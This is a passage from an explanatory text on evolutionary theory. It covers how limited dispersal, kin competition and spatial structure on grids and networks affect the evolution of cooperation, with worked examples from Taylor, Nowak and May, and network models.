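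The result changes if a group of cooperators can keep out rare free-riders without outside help. This happens in the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does better by cooperating once enough others do. Any amount of conflict between groups then eventually makes the whole population cooperate, provided that all-cooperator groups are also the most likely to win.

Cooperative groups might also lose to less cooperative ones. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) studies this harder case using a ring of groups, each with around 100 individuals. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma within their group, and each group also plays one against its two neighbours, so cooperation is at a disadvantage at both levels. When a group splits, its members divide at random and one half replaces a neighbouring group. The two halves usually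 differ a little in how cooperative they are, so splitting creates some of the variation that selection between groups needs.

Cooperation survived in this model if selection within groups was not too strong and selection between groups was local, for example when a group died out and its more successful neighbour replaced it. Picking the best or worst group from the whole ring had much less effect. The most successful groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so when they expand they often replace other cooperators.

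## Why is clustering among relatives not enough?

In many species, individuals stay near their birthplace. Seeds fall near the parent plant, and a dividing bacterium leaves two cells side by side. Hamilton (1964) called such populations "viscous", and biologists now also speak of limited dispersal. Hamilton reasoned that individuals in these populations live mostly among relatives, so they could help kin without needing to recognise them. He therefore expected helping to be most common in the species that move least, and unrestrained competition in those that mix most freely.

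Relatives who live side by side also compete for the same food and space. Hamilton recognized part of this problem in the same paper. He considered populations divided into "standard-sized batches", each with a fixed local supply of whatever its members need to reproduce, and noted that selection then works more slowly, at half its normal speed when individuals compete in pairs. The effect of this local competition turned out to be much larger than a slowdown.

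### Cooperators with nowhere to send their offspring

In 1992 David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin simulated a population that, unlike those in the haystack models, never mixed. Breeding females lived on a grid, interacted with their neighbours and left their offspring close by. Neighbours were highly related, as Hamilton had expected, but this did not help cooperation. Patches of cooperators could not export their extra offspring to the rest of the grid, and neighbouring free-riders easily invaded them.

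Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, points out that cooperation spread only if a cooperator's own share of the benefit was larger than its cost. The same condition applies in a fully mixed population, so clustering gave cooperation no advantage, whatever the dispersal rate. Taylor then shows why in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### Taylor's calculation

The population consists of a very large number of patches, each with N breeding females that reproduce asexually. Every generation goes through four steps:

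1. Each cooperator pays c to produce a total benefit b, which all N females on the patch share equally, herself included.
2. Each female has many offspring, a few more or fewer depending on her payoff, and dies.
3. Each offspring stays on the patch with probability s. Otherwise it moves to a distant patch where it has no relatives.
4. Residents and newcomers compete for the N breeding places on each patch, and the losers die.

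Step 1 is the public goods game. Taylor assumes weak selection, meaning that b and c are small compared with a female's normal number of offspring, and adds up everything that one cooperative act does to the cooperator's inclusive fitness:

W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

The cooperator has c fewer offspring of her own, and her relatedness to them is 1. The patch as a whole gains b offspring, and her average relatedness to them is R. This average includes her own offspring, so it corresponds to the self-counted r from earlier.

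General discussions of kinship leave out the last term. The act adds b − c offspring, and a fraction s of them stay and take breeding places that others would have had. Of those others, a fraction s were born on the patch and are related to the cooperator by R, while the rest are unrelated newcomers. So her relatives lose s × s × (b − c) places, which the last term weights by R.

To find R, pick two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother and are identical. If they have different mothers, they are related only if both mothers were themselves born on the patch, which has probability s², and then their relatedness is again R. This gives

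R = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N]·s²R, or R = 1/[N − (N − 1)s²].

With five females per patch and a 0.9 chance of staying, R is 1/1.76, or about 0.57, which is higher than the relatedness of full siblings in a sexual species. If neighbours didn't compete, cooperation would spread whenever b was more than 1.76 times c. But with competition included, when b = 3 and c = 1, the three terms are −1, +1.70 and −0.92. They add up to −0.22, so cooperation declines.

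The same happens at every dispersal rate. The equation for R can be rearranged to N(R − s²R) = 1 − s²R, and putting this into the sum leaves

W = (b/N − c)(1 − s²R).

The second bracket is always positive, so cooperation spreads only if b/N is larger than c. With N = 5, b must be more than five times c, the same as if the females on each patch were unrelated.

| Chance of staying, s | Relatedness, R | b/c needed if neighbours did not compete | b/c actually needed | W when b = 3 and c = 1 |
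|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 5 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 5 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 5 | −0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 5 | −0.04 |

Only weak altruism can therefore spread, as in random groups that last one generation. Staying at home slows the cooperators' decline, as the last column shows, but can't reverse it.

In the example with s = 0.9, suppose the cooperator's help lets another female on the patch have one more offspring. The cooperator's relatedness to that offspring is s²R, or 0.46. But the offspring takes places that the cooperator's relatives might otherwise have filled, and the expected loss to her is also s²R, or 0.46. Helping the neighbour is therefore worth nothing to her. An extra offspring of her own is worth 1 − 0.46, or 0.54, so only her own share of the benefit, b/N, can offset the cost.

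### How general is the result?

Taylor found the same condition for sexual reproduction, both in ordinary diploid species and in species such as ants and bees, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs. In *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, Taylor then replaced the patches with single sites spread over a line, a plane or three-dimensional space, and allowed any pattern of dispersal that is the same everywhere. Again, helping neighbours added nothing to the helper's inclusive fitness, however closely related they were.

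Taylor describes this as a balance between genetic closeness, which is the chance that a neighbour carries the same genes, and competitive closeness, which is the extent to which the neighbour's offspring will compete with carriers of those genes. Long-distance migration removes offspring from local competition, but it doesn't help altruism because it lowers the relatedness between neighbours by just as much. Room for extra offspring, which Taylor calls elasticity, does help. Hamilton suspected this by 1971, when he wrote that a population without long-range migration or "elastic expansion from vigorous areas" would be rather hostile to altruism.

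A difference in how far sons and daughters move can also upset the balance. If sons move further, brothers compete with each other less than sisters do, so selection favours help between brothers more. In a one-dimensional model where pollen disperses but ovules do not, Taylor found that helping an immediate neighbour could raise the helper's inclusive fitness, while helping individuals further away lowered it, even if helping did not reduce the helper's own survival or reproduction.

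Some animals behave roughly as the result predicts. In several species of fig wasp, wingless males never leave the fig they were born in and compete there for mates. Platt and Bever report in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation* that researchers found no link between how closely these males were related and how aggressive they were, and that a study of beetle larvae inside seeds had the same result. Mammal siblings in one womb are an even clearer case, because they are close kin but share a supply that only their mother can increase. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank found the same effect when modelling fig wasp sex ratios. He explains in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) that an extra son is worth less to a mother if she is related to the males he will compete with.

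These observations fit Taylor's model, but they come from animals chosen partly because their local resources are fixed. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* reports different results.

In this 2024 simulation, agents controlled by small, evolving neural networks could feed one another. One test removed the agents' ability to recognise kin, and another placed newborns at random instead of near their parents. Random placement weakened the evolution of kin-directed feeding considerably more than removing kin recognition did. So limited dispersal can promote helping, and the question is which of Taylor's assumptions must be relaxed for it to do so.

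### Helping before the offspring leave

One of those assumptions is that Taylor's females help each other after they have settled. Suppose instead that each female has k offspring, which help one another just before they disperse. The condition for cooperation is still b/N > c, but now kN individuals share the benefit, so each helper gets back far less.

With N = 5, k = 10, b = 6 and c = 1, fifty young share the benefit and each receives 0.12. A helper gives up 1 and gets 0.12 back, which is strong altruism. Selection favours helping when b/N exceeds c, and here b/N is 1.2. This is because a fifth of the young on the patch are the helper's siblings, and they are more closely related to it than the individuals they will displace.

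The condition still doesn't depend on the dispersal rate. Help before dispersal can evolve because families are together then, and it evolves just as easily if everyone later moves away as if most stay. It is an exception to the rule that strong altruism fails, but it doesn't support Hamilton's prediction that species that move less should cooperate more.

### When parents survive

In Taylor's model all the mothers die each generation. Taylor and Irwin (2000), in *Overlapping generations can promote altruistic behavior*, let some mothers survive and keep their breeding places, and found that this favours cooperation. Survival raises relatedness within a patch without making relatives compete any harder. *Sex-biased demography modulates male harm across the genome* relies on the same mechanism in its model of males that harm females.

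The kind of help now matters too. If half the females in our example survive each generation, with N = 5 and s = 0.9 as before, a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch rises from 0.57 to 0.66.

| Help that increases a neighbour's | Relatedness to the one who gains | Expected relatedness to the one who loses a place | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of offspring | 0.57 | 0.53 | 3.7 |
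| Chance of survival | 0.57 | 0.59 | 6.2 |

Helping a neighbour reproduce is now worthwhile, because those who gain are slightly closer kin than those who lose. But helping her survive is now worse than helping a stranger, for whom the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) would have to exceed 5.

Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, explain the difference by identifying who loses out when a neighbour is helped. In a population of fixed size, every extra individual takes a place that another would have filled. If help lets a neighbour survive, the losers are the mothers living close enough to have filled her place with their own offspring, one dispersal step away. If help lets her have more offspring, these first disperse and then compete with the offspring of other mothers, who may live a further step away. The losers in this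 second case are therefore more distant and, on average, less related to the helper.

When no adults survive, the effects of kinship and competition balance two steps from the actor, so help with reproduction gains nothing in Taylor's original model. As survival increases, the balance point moves closer to the actor, and the losses from extra offspring then fall beyond it. Grafen and Archetti use the same argument to explain why cooperation on a network can depend on the update rule.

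### Leaving when the patch is crowded

In Taylor's model, offspring leave their patch with a fixed probability, however crowded it is. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, let that probability depend on crowding. In their model, the young help one another survive before dispersing, and some of those that leave die on the way. If the probability of leaving is fixed, b must again be more than N times c, whatever the dispersal rate or the risk of dying on the way.

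If the young can adjust, selection leads them to a simple pattern in which every patch keeps the same number of residents and any surplus leaves. Extra young produced by cooperation then no longer displace relatives at home. Some of them die on the journey, so there is still a cost, but it is smaller than the cost of competing with kin. With five breeders per patch, Kanwal and Gardner's formulas give these values:

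| Share of dispersers that die | Share of young that disperse | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 19% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 12% | 2.0 |

Cooperation evolves more easily when the young move less, as Hamilton predicted. Kanwal and Gardner confirmed the pattern by simulating 25 populations of 50,000 breeders for 20,000 generations. The result requires that animals can sense crowding and avoid it. If they prefer crowded patches, competition among kin gets worse and cooperation evolves less easily than in Taylor's model.

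Relatives can also disperse together. Individuals that disperse one by one escape competition with their kin but no longer live among them. A group that moves as a unit stays highly related and competes with strangers when it arrives. Some social insect colonies split this way to form new ones, and bacteria can break away from a biofilm in clumps. Platt and Bever listed group dispersal among the conditions that strongly promote cooperation, but noted that support for it was still largely theoretical.

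### Room to grow

In Taylor's model every breeding site is full, so any gain for one individual is a loss for another. Alizon and Taylor (2008), in *Empty Sites can Promote Altruistic Behavior*, allowed some sites to stay empty and chose the other rules so that extra offspring would do little harm to their neighbours. Hamilton's rule then held. Helping had only one remaining drawback, which was that it made empty sites slightly more likely to be filled and so left a little less room for later offspring. Cooperators did best when an intermediate number of sites were empty.

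Empty space doesn't always help cooperation much. In *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism*, Lion and Gandon studied a model in which offspring can settle only in empty neighbouring sites. As the habitat empties, the remaining neighbours are more closely related, but there are fewer of them to help, and the second effect is slightly stronger. Helpers also face what Lion and Gandon call an ecological cost, because neighbours that reproduce more fill up the space around the helpers. Cooperation can evolve in this model, but how full the habitat is makes little difference. It matters much more under one of the update rules they tried, where cooperation fails in a full habitat but can succeed in a partly empty one.

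Cooperation can also make room for more cooperators. *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that infects plants, carries a ring of DNA that makes the plant produce compounds called opines. Only bacteria with that DNA can feed on them. Causing the infection puts a cell at a disadvantage, but it lets the area support more bacteria of the same kind. Platt and Bever argue that such cases are common among microbes, which often release substances that free up food, whereas a family of birds can't easily add nesting places.

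They extend Hamilton's rule to cover this:

rb + d(e₁ + r·e₂) > c.

Here e₁ and e₂ are how much an individual's own cooperation and its neighbours' cooperation enlarge the group, and d is the effect of a larger group on its members' fitness. Growth works against cooperation when the group is crowded into a fixed space, because d is then negative, but favours it when larger groups send out more migrants or survive longer, which makes d positive.

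If the extra offspring in our five-female example displaced only half as many others, the required b/c would drop from 5 to about 2.3. Taylor cautions that no place can keep expanding forever, so cooperators must keep reaching new places with room to grow.

### Unequal breeders

Taylor's cancellation can fail even without changes to his life cycle. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, point out that it uses the number N both to divide up the benefit and to calculate relatedness. The division depends on how many individuals are present, while relatedness depends on the *effective* size of the patch, meaning the number of equally successful breeders that would produce the same relatedness. If a few females have most of the offspring, the effective size is smaller than the actual one.

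The two effects cancel exactly only if both sizes are equal, which Whitlock and Van Dyken say is uncommon in nature. When the effective size is smaller, strong altruism can evolve, and it evolves more easily when individuals disperse less. Taylor's result is therefore best read as a baseline, which shows that high relatedness alone does not determine whether altruism evolves.

### Where individuals help and where they compete

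All these exceptions change how far competition reaches compared with help. Kanwal and Gardner measure this with the *scale of competition*, a, which is the extent to which extra individuals on a patch intensify competition among those born there. When dispersal does not depend on crowding, cooperation spreads if

c/b < (r − ar)/(1 − ar),

where r is average relatedness on the patch. The right side is relatedness measured against an individual's competitors instead of the whole population, an approach that David Queller proposed in 1994. It asks whether those who receive help are more closely related to the helper than those who lose out.

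In Taylor's model with no deaths during dispersal, a is s². With r = 0.57 and a = 0.81, the right side is 0.2, so b must again be five times c. If all competition were local, a would be 1 and the right side zero, so no benefit would be large enough. If competition were spread over the whole population, a would be zero and relatedness would have its full effect. This is roughly what happens when haystack groups scatter into a common pool.

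Platt and Bever describe other ways to do the same accounting, such as adding the harm to displaced relatives to the cost c or subtracting it from the benefit b. Leaving the harm out is a mistake that is easy to miss when measured relatedness is high.

*Kin Selection in the RNA World* applies the distinction to molecules that might have existed before cells. RNA molecules that diffuse slowly over a surface stay near their relatives but also compete with them for building blocks and binding sites. If the molecules copy one another inside small vesicles that then spread out, the extra copies displace molecules elsewhere, so cooperation is more likely to survive.

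Competition can reach further than help even if no individual travels far. *Competition for resources may reinforce the evolution of altruism* (van Baalen and Yamauchi, 2019) presents a model in which the resource diffuses through space, so a cluster of relatives draws on food that would otherwise have reached other clusters. In the model, this pushes clusters further apart and strengthens selection for altruism. Experiments with bacteria have directly tested the effect of local and global competition by changing where the cells compete without changing their relatedness.

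## When do cooperators survive on a fixed grid or network?

On a grid or network, each individual has its own small set of neighbours, whereas all the females on one of Taylor's patches share the same neighbourhood. A cooperator in the middle of a cluster can therefore have only cooperators as neighbours, while those at the edge also have free-riders next to them. Whether the cluster grows depends on the payoffs along its edge and on the update rule, which determines who replaces whom.

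### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put a version of the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, with one cooperator or free-rider on each square. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A free-rider earns T from a cooperator, where T is more than 1, and all other payoffs are 0. These payoffs are slightly better for cooperators than those in the donation game, where a cooperator loses c by helping a free-rider.

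In the best-known version, every individual plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself, and its score is the sum of the payoffs. Each square then takes the type of the highest scorer among its current occupant and the eight neighbours. All squares update at once, and nothing in the process is random.

A lone cooperator earns 1 while each of its neighbours earns T, so it disappears immediately. A three-by-three block of cooperators does much better. The table gives the payoffs in and around such a block when T is 1.9 and everyone else is a free-rider.

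| Individual | Cooperators it plays with | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre | 9, counting itself | 9 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 6, counting itself | 6 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 4, counting itself | 4 |
| Free-rider facing the middle of a side | 3 | 5.7 |
| Free-rider facing the end of a side | 2 | 3.8 |
| Free-rider diagonally outside a corner | 1 | 1.9 |

The free-riders along each side lose their squares, because each touches a cooperator that earns 6 and none of them earns more than 5.7. The four diagonal squares also become cooperative, since the corner cooperator earns 4, more than the 3.8 earned by the free-riders nearby. A corner cooperator earns less than some of the free-riders around it, but its square stays cooperative because it also touches the centre, which has the highest score. The block therefore grows to five by five and keeps growing in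 the same way.

This works as long as T is below 2, because then 6 is more than 3T and 4 is more than 2T. If T is 2.1, the block doesn't change. The free-riders at the sides earn 6.3 and keep their squares, but they can't take any from the cooperators, because every cooperator still touches the centre.

Free-riders can spread too. When T is 1.9, a single free-rider on a grid of cooperators earns 8T, or 15.2, and takes over all eight squares around it. Each corner of the new block then touches five cooperators and earns 9.5, while no cooperator can earn more than 9. The corners earn more than any cooperator whenever T is above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, clusters of each type can grow into the other, and the grid never settles. Nowak and May found that cooperators made up about 32% of the grid in the long run, from almost any starting mixture. If individuals don't play with themselves, the range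 in which both types can spread is much narrower, from 1.6 to about 1.67.

### Changing one square at a time

Cooperators win along the straight edges of their clusters, where each free-rider has only three cooperating neighbors. A free-rider in a notch has cooperators on five of its eight neighboring squares and beats them all. When squares change one at a time in random order, the edges become ragged and contain more of these notches.

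In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reran the model this way and found that free-riders took over in a case where cooperators had survived before. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied the next year that if T is lower, cooperators can survive without simultaneous updating and with some randomness in who gets copied. So clusters can protect cooperation under less artificial rules, but over a smaller range of payoffs than the original model suggested.

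The tutorial *Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) describes the same conflict in larger groups on a grid, where opportunities to cluster help cooperators and random noise helps free-riders. Cooperators in larger groups need a more valuable public good to survive, because free-riders exploit larger groups more efficiently. If the good is worth too little, cooperators die out as they would in a well-mixed population.

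### Why b/c must exceed the number of neighbours

The limits of 1.8 and 2 apply only to Nowak and May's grid and copying rule. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a more general condition. In its model, N individuals sit on a network where everyone has k neighbours and plays the donation game with each of them. Under *death-birth* updating, a random individual dies and the offspring of one of its neighbours fills the empty site. Each neighbour's chance of filling it is proportional to its fitness. Selection is weak, so payoffs change these chances only slightly.

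Without mutation, one type eventually takes over the whole network, if only by luck. If payoffs made no difference, the descendants of a single cooperator would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. In large populations this happens when

b/c > k.

On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, b must be more than four times c.

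Ohtsuki and colleagues derive the rule using *pair approximation*, which tracks the share of cooperators and the chance P(C|C) that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, but ignores larger patterns. Under weak selection, payoffs change the share of cooperators only slowly, while births and deaths keep rearranging neighbours whatever the payoffs are. Clustering, measured by P(C|C), therefore settles long before the share of cooperators has changed much.

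We can find out where it settles by counting pairs of neighbouring cooperators. Suppose a cooperator's offspring replaces a free-rider. Its parent is next to it and cooperates, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability P(C|D). On average this creates 1 + (k − 1)P(C|D) new pairs. If a free-rider's offspring replaces a cooperator, the parent is a free-rider, and (k − 1)P(C|C) pairs disappear. Both events are about equally common when payoffs hardly matter, so the number of pairs stays steady when

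(k − 1)·P(C|C) = 1 + (k − 1)·P(C|D).

Rearranging this gives the assortment:

r = P(C|C) − P(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

When each individual has four neighbours, r is one-third regardless of how common cooperators are. If half the population cooperates, two-thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one-third of a free-rider's.

Under death-birth updating, b/c must be more than k, a slightly higher threshold than the k − 1 given by putting this r straight into Hamilton's rule. The difference arises because a cooperator has to do better than its competitors, which are the other neighbours of the individual that died. That individual gave a cooperator and a free-rider next to it the same payoff, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can make a difference. Among these, the cooperator has on average (k − 1)r = 1 more cooperator than the free-rider has, so it receives b more. But helping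 its k neighbours lowers its own payoff by kc, so it comes out ahead only if b is more than kc.

The same method works for other games. In the model from Li, Wu and Wang (2013), *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse*, each individual hosts a public goods game with its k neighbours and joins the games they host. Cooperation then requires b/c to exceed (k + 1)²/(k + 3), which is about 3.6 for k = 4, compared with 5 for random groups of five.

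Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, let the game between two neighbours change over time, as it might with the seasons. If the game is always a donation game, scaled so that mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, selection favours cooperation over free-riding when the average of c/(b − c) is below 1/(k − 1). Suppose everyone has four neighbours (k = 4), and b is 3c half the time and 11c the other half. The average is 0.3, just below the threshold of 1/3, so cooperation can succeed even though it would fail if b were always 3c.

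### The same clustering under other update rules

Ohtsuki and colleagues also tried *birth-death* updating, in which fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Clustering settles at the same 1/(k − 1), but selection never favours cooperation, however large b is.

This is because the competitors are now direct neighbours. The population changes only when a cooperator's offspring replaces a neighbouring free-rider, or the reverse. A free-rider in such a pair still has one fewer cooperator among its other neighbours, but the cooperator it competes with helps it, which makes up the difference. The table compares the two update rules for k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, with half the population cooperating. In the death-birth column, the individual that died was a free-rider.

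| | Death-birth: both live next to an empty site | Birth-death: they live next to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators next to the cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperators next to the free-rider | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperator's payoff | 6 | 6 |
| Free-rider's payoff | 5 | 10 |

Under birth-death updating, the benefits are equal, so the cooperator is worse off by its full cost of 4. The same is true under *pairwise comparison*, where an individual looks at one random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour if the neighbour earned more. As on Taylor's patches, the help that goes to competitors cancels the gain from having cooperative neighbours.

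*Imitation* updating lies in between. A random individual either keeps its type or copies a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs, and cooperation needs b/c to exceed k + 2. Because the individual's own payoff affects the choice, a free-rider at the edge of a cluster, whose payoff tends to be high, is less likely to switch.

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, find that cooperators generally do better when an individual's competitors overlap less with the partners it helps. They add that the result for birth-death updating reverses if higher fitness makes individuals live longer instead of reproducing more. A randomly chosen individual then reproduces, and its neighbours compete to avoid being replaced. Those neighbours tend not to be each other's partners, so cooperation can succeed.

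Before applying the rule b/c > k, we therefore need to know how a species fills vacancies. Seedlings competing for the gap left by a dead tree resemble death-birth updating. A dividing cell that pushes a neighbour aside is closer to birth-death updating. Human imitation might follow any of these rules or none, and only experiments with people can settle the question.

Clustering by itself also does little for a type that gives no help. In *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation*, Xiao and Wu (2019) left out the game and placed two mutants with a fixed fitness on a ring, using death-birth updating. Whether the mutants started side by side or apart made almost no difference under weak selection, but it mattered under stronger selection. In a ring of six where mutants are twice as fit as the others, their formulas give two adjacent mutants a 71% chance of taking over,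 compared with 64% for two that start apart. Separated mutants do slightly worse with one individual between them than with two.

### Small populations

Pair approximation assumes an infinite network without short loops such as triangles. Later methods gave exact results for finite networks. If all N individuals have k neighbours, death-birth updating favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

(N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

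For N = 100 and k = 4, this is 98/23, or about 4.26. It drops to 4.02 with 1,000 individuals and rises to 6 with 20. If everyone has links to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough.

Crossing the threshold may barely change a single cooperator's chance of taking over. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01, the formula gives a chance of about 1.09%, compared with 1% if payoffs had no effect. "Selection favours cooperation" here means that a takeover is slightly more likely but still rare. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) likewise cautions against comparing two population structures by their critical b/c alone.

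### A method for any network

In most real networks, some individuals have many more neighbours than others. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, worked out the exact threshold for any network under weak selection. Their method comes from *coalescent theory*, which geneticists use to trace individuals back to common ancestors. For death-birth updating it has four steps:

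1. Follow each individual's ancestry backwards. When payoffs hardly matter, every individual descends from a random neighbour of its site, so the line of ancestors wanders through the network at random.
2. For every pair of individuals, calculate how long it takes on average for their two lines to meet in a common ancestor. This means solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair. The longer the lines take to meet, the more time the two individuals spend as different types.
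3. Average these times over pairs at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. Call the averages t₁, t₂ and t₃.
4. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) is larger than c·t₂.

The last step compares a cooperator with the individuals two steps away, which compete with it whenever the site between them becomes empty. The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away from it, and its competitors' neighbours are three steps away. So t₃ − t₁ measures how much more often the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than its competitors' neighbours do, and t₂ measures how much more often the cooperator bears the cost than its competitors do. With 100 individuals and four neighbours each, t₁ = 99, t₂ = 98 and t₃ = 122, so t₂/(t₃ − t₁) is again 98/23.

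Small changes to a network can have large effects on cooperation. In a star, where one hub connects to many leaves that have no other links, t₁ and t₃ are equal and cooperation can never succeed. But joining two large stars by their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5. Joining many stars by linking all their hubs lowers it to 1.5, which is less than the average number of neighbours.

Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) for cooperation in 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. They found that cooperation could succeed in 71% of the networks, and that in every one of those, b/c had to exceed the average number of neighbours. But two networks whose individuals have the same numbers of neighbours can have different thresholds.

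Links can also differ in strength, so that individuals interact more with some neighbours than with others. Suppose everyone in a large population has five neighbours. If all the links are equally strong, b/c must exceed 5. If each individual has one close partner, with a link ten times as strong as the other four, the threshold falls to about 1.9. Allen and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best where strong ties join pairs. In data on wild asses and Grevy's zebras, they found that the herds behave like well-mixed populations if every recorded association counts equally, but that the networks can support cooperation if close associations count more. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, express the idea as an "effective degree", a count of an individual's neighbours that allows for the strength of each link.

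### Weak and stronger selection

All these thresholds assume that payoffs barely affect reproduction. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, the predictions stayed accurate when cooperating reduced an individual's fitness by as much as 2.5%, the reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows how the strength of selection changes the outcome on a grid of 10,000 individuals under death-birth updating. When selection is very weak, the pattern looks like random drift and one type soon takes over. When selection is ten times stronger, cooperators and free-riders coexist in a shifting pattern, much as in Nowak and May's model. We can't use a theory of which type is more likely to take over to predict how many cooperators such a mixture will contain.

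A fast general method for stronger selection probably does not exist, because finding one would prove that P equals NP. Computers could then quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining theory with simulation. They add that pair approximation, unlike exact calculation, misses the effect of triangles in public goods games.

Computing power limits the exact method even under weak selection, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. Wang and colleagues report that a network of about 1,000 individuals is already too large for a laptop's memory, and that the largest in the literature has about 5,000. By contrast, a laptop can easily simulate a grid of 160,000. The theory has still expanded quickly, and now covers groups larger than two, networks with several layers, and networks whose links change.

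### When space reduces cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, clusters can protect cooperators, who do best next to other cooperators. This is not true of the Snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it takes a total effort of c and is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. As long as b is larger than c, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other.

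Both types therefore survive in a well-mixed population, where the share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, that is one-half. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that putting the game on a grid often lowers this share, and can eliminate cooperators if c is high. This surprised researchers who had concluded from the prisoner's dilemma that spatial structure always helps cooperators.

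In this game, shovelling helps a player most among free-riders, where a shoveller gets b − c and a non-shoveller gets nothing. But on a grid, cooperators often have to compete with those same free-riders. Although both types can do equally well on average across the population, when a cooperator competes with a neighbouring free-rider, the free-rider always gets c more from their encounter.

Hauert and Miękisz isolate this effect by changing the well-mixed model so that competitors always play each other as well as k − 1 random partners. The share of cooperators drops to

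1 − [(k + 1)/(k − 1)]·c/(2b − c).

With k = 4, b = 3 and c = 2, the predicted share of cooperators falls from one-half to one-sixth, even though the population has no clusters. In simulations with pairwise comparison, a grid had more cooperators than this altered model predicts at every cost tested, but fewer than the ordinary well-mixed model predicts when costs were high.

Clustering itself still helps cooperators in the Snowdrift game, but being near their competitors hurts them, and the harm can be greater than the benefit. Hauert and Miękisz conclude that space is always beneficial under the fairer comparison. That comparison explains where the loss comes from but doesn't remove it, because animals that settle next to their competitors get both effects. The update rule also matters. Under death-birth updating, where competitors tend not to play each other, Hauert and Miękisz's calculations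 and simulations gave more cooperation on a grid than in a well-mixed population.

Something similar can happen in public goods games when each further contribution is worth a little more than the last. Li and colleagues found that cooperation did worst in these games when players had a moderate number of neighbours. Clustering helps cooperators when players have few neighbours, and the growing value of contributions makes up for the loss of clustering when they have many.

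### Do hubs help?

In some networks, a few hubs have many links while most individuals have only a few. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, which is mainly about networks whose links change, cites earlier work in which this inequality greatly increased the survival of cooperation under strong selection. The usual explanation depends on adding up each individual's payoffs over all its links. A cooperator at a hub earns a lot, so its neighbours copy it, and it then earns even more. A free-rider at a hub also earns a lot at first, but its earnings soon fall because its neighbours copy it and leave it with nobody to exploit.

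The advantage can disappear under other assumptions. Allen and colleagues average payoffs over an individual's links, so a hub doesn't earn more just by having more links, and their star network allows no cooperation. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of network with about four neighbours per individual on average, under weak selection and death-birth updating. Cooperation required the highest b/c on the network with hubs.

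They also let individuals' fitness depend partly on how well their neighbours do. Cooperation needs a lower b/c across the whole network if one individual's fitness rises with its neighbours' payoffs, and a higher b/c if that individual's fitness falls as those payoffs rise. In the network with hubs, this effect was roughly proportional to the individual's number of neighbours, so hubs could help or hinder cooperation.

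## How can moving populations sort cooperators without recognition?

On a fixed grid, a cluster of cooperators stays together because individuals can't move. But fish, birds, grazing mammals and many microbes live in groups that keep merging and splitting. This movement separates relatives, brings free-riders to cooperators they haven't yet exploited, and cuts short the repeated encounters that reciprocity needs. In the model of migrating groups described earlier, just ten random migrants per generation lowered relatedness to 1/21. Biologists therefore expected mobility to destroy assortment unless animals could recognise cooperators and seek them out.

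A little random movement can help cooperators that have already formed clusters. In *Universal role of migration in the evolution of cooperation*, Yang, Wang and Wang (2010) used Nowak and May's payoffs but let individuals move randomly over a plane or a network. On networks, cooperators usually did better than in a motionless population when each individual had a one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping to a neighbouring site at each step. Free-riders took over when everyone jumped at every step.

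Several individuals could share a site in this model, so a cooperator that moved inwards from the edge of a cluster raised the payoffs of the cooperators it joined. In one example, a cross of five cooperators that would otherwise have stayed the same size grew to twelve after such a move. But individuals also copied their neighbours, and copying alone creates clusters. It is harder to explain how movement could sort a population that starts out mixed.

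### Leaving a poor place

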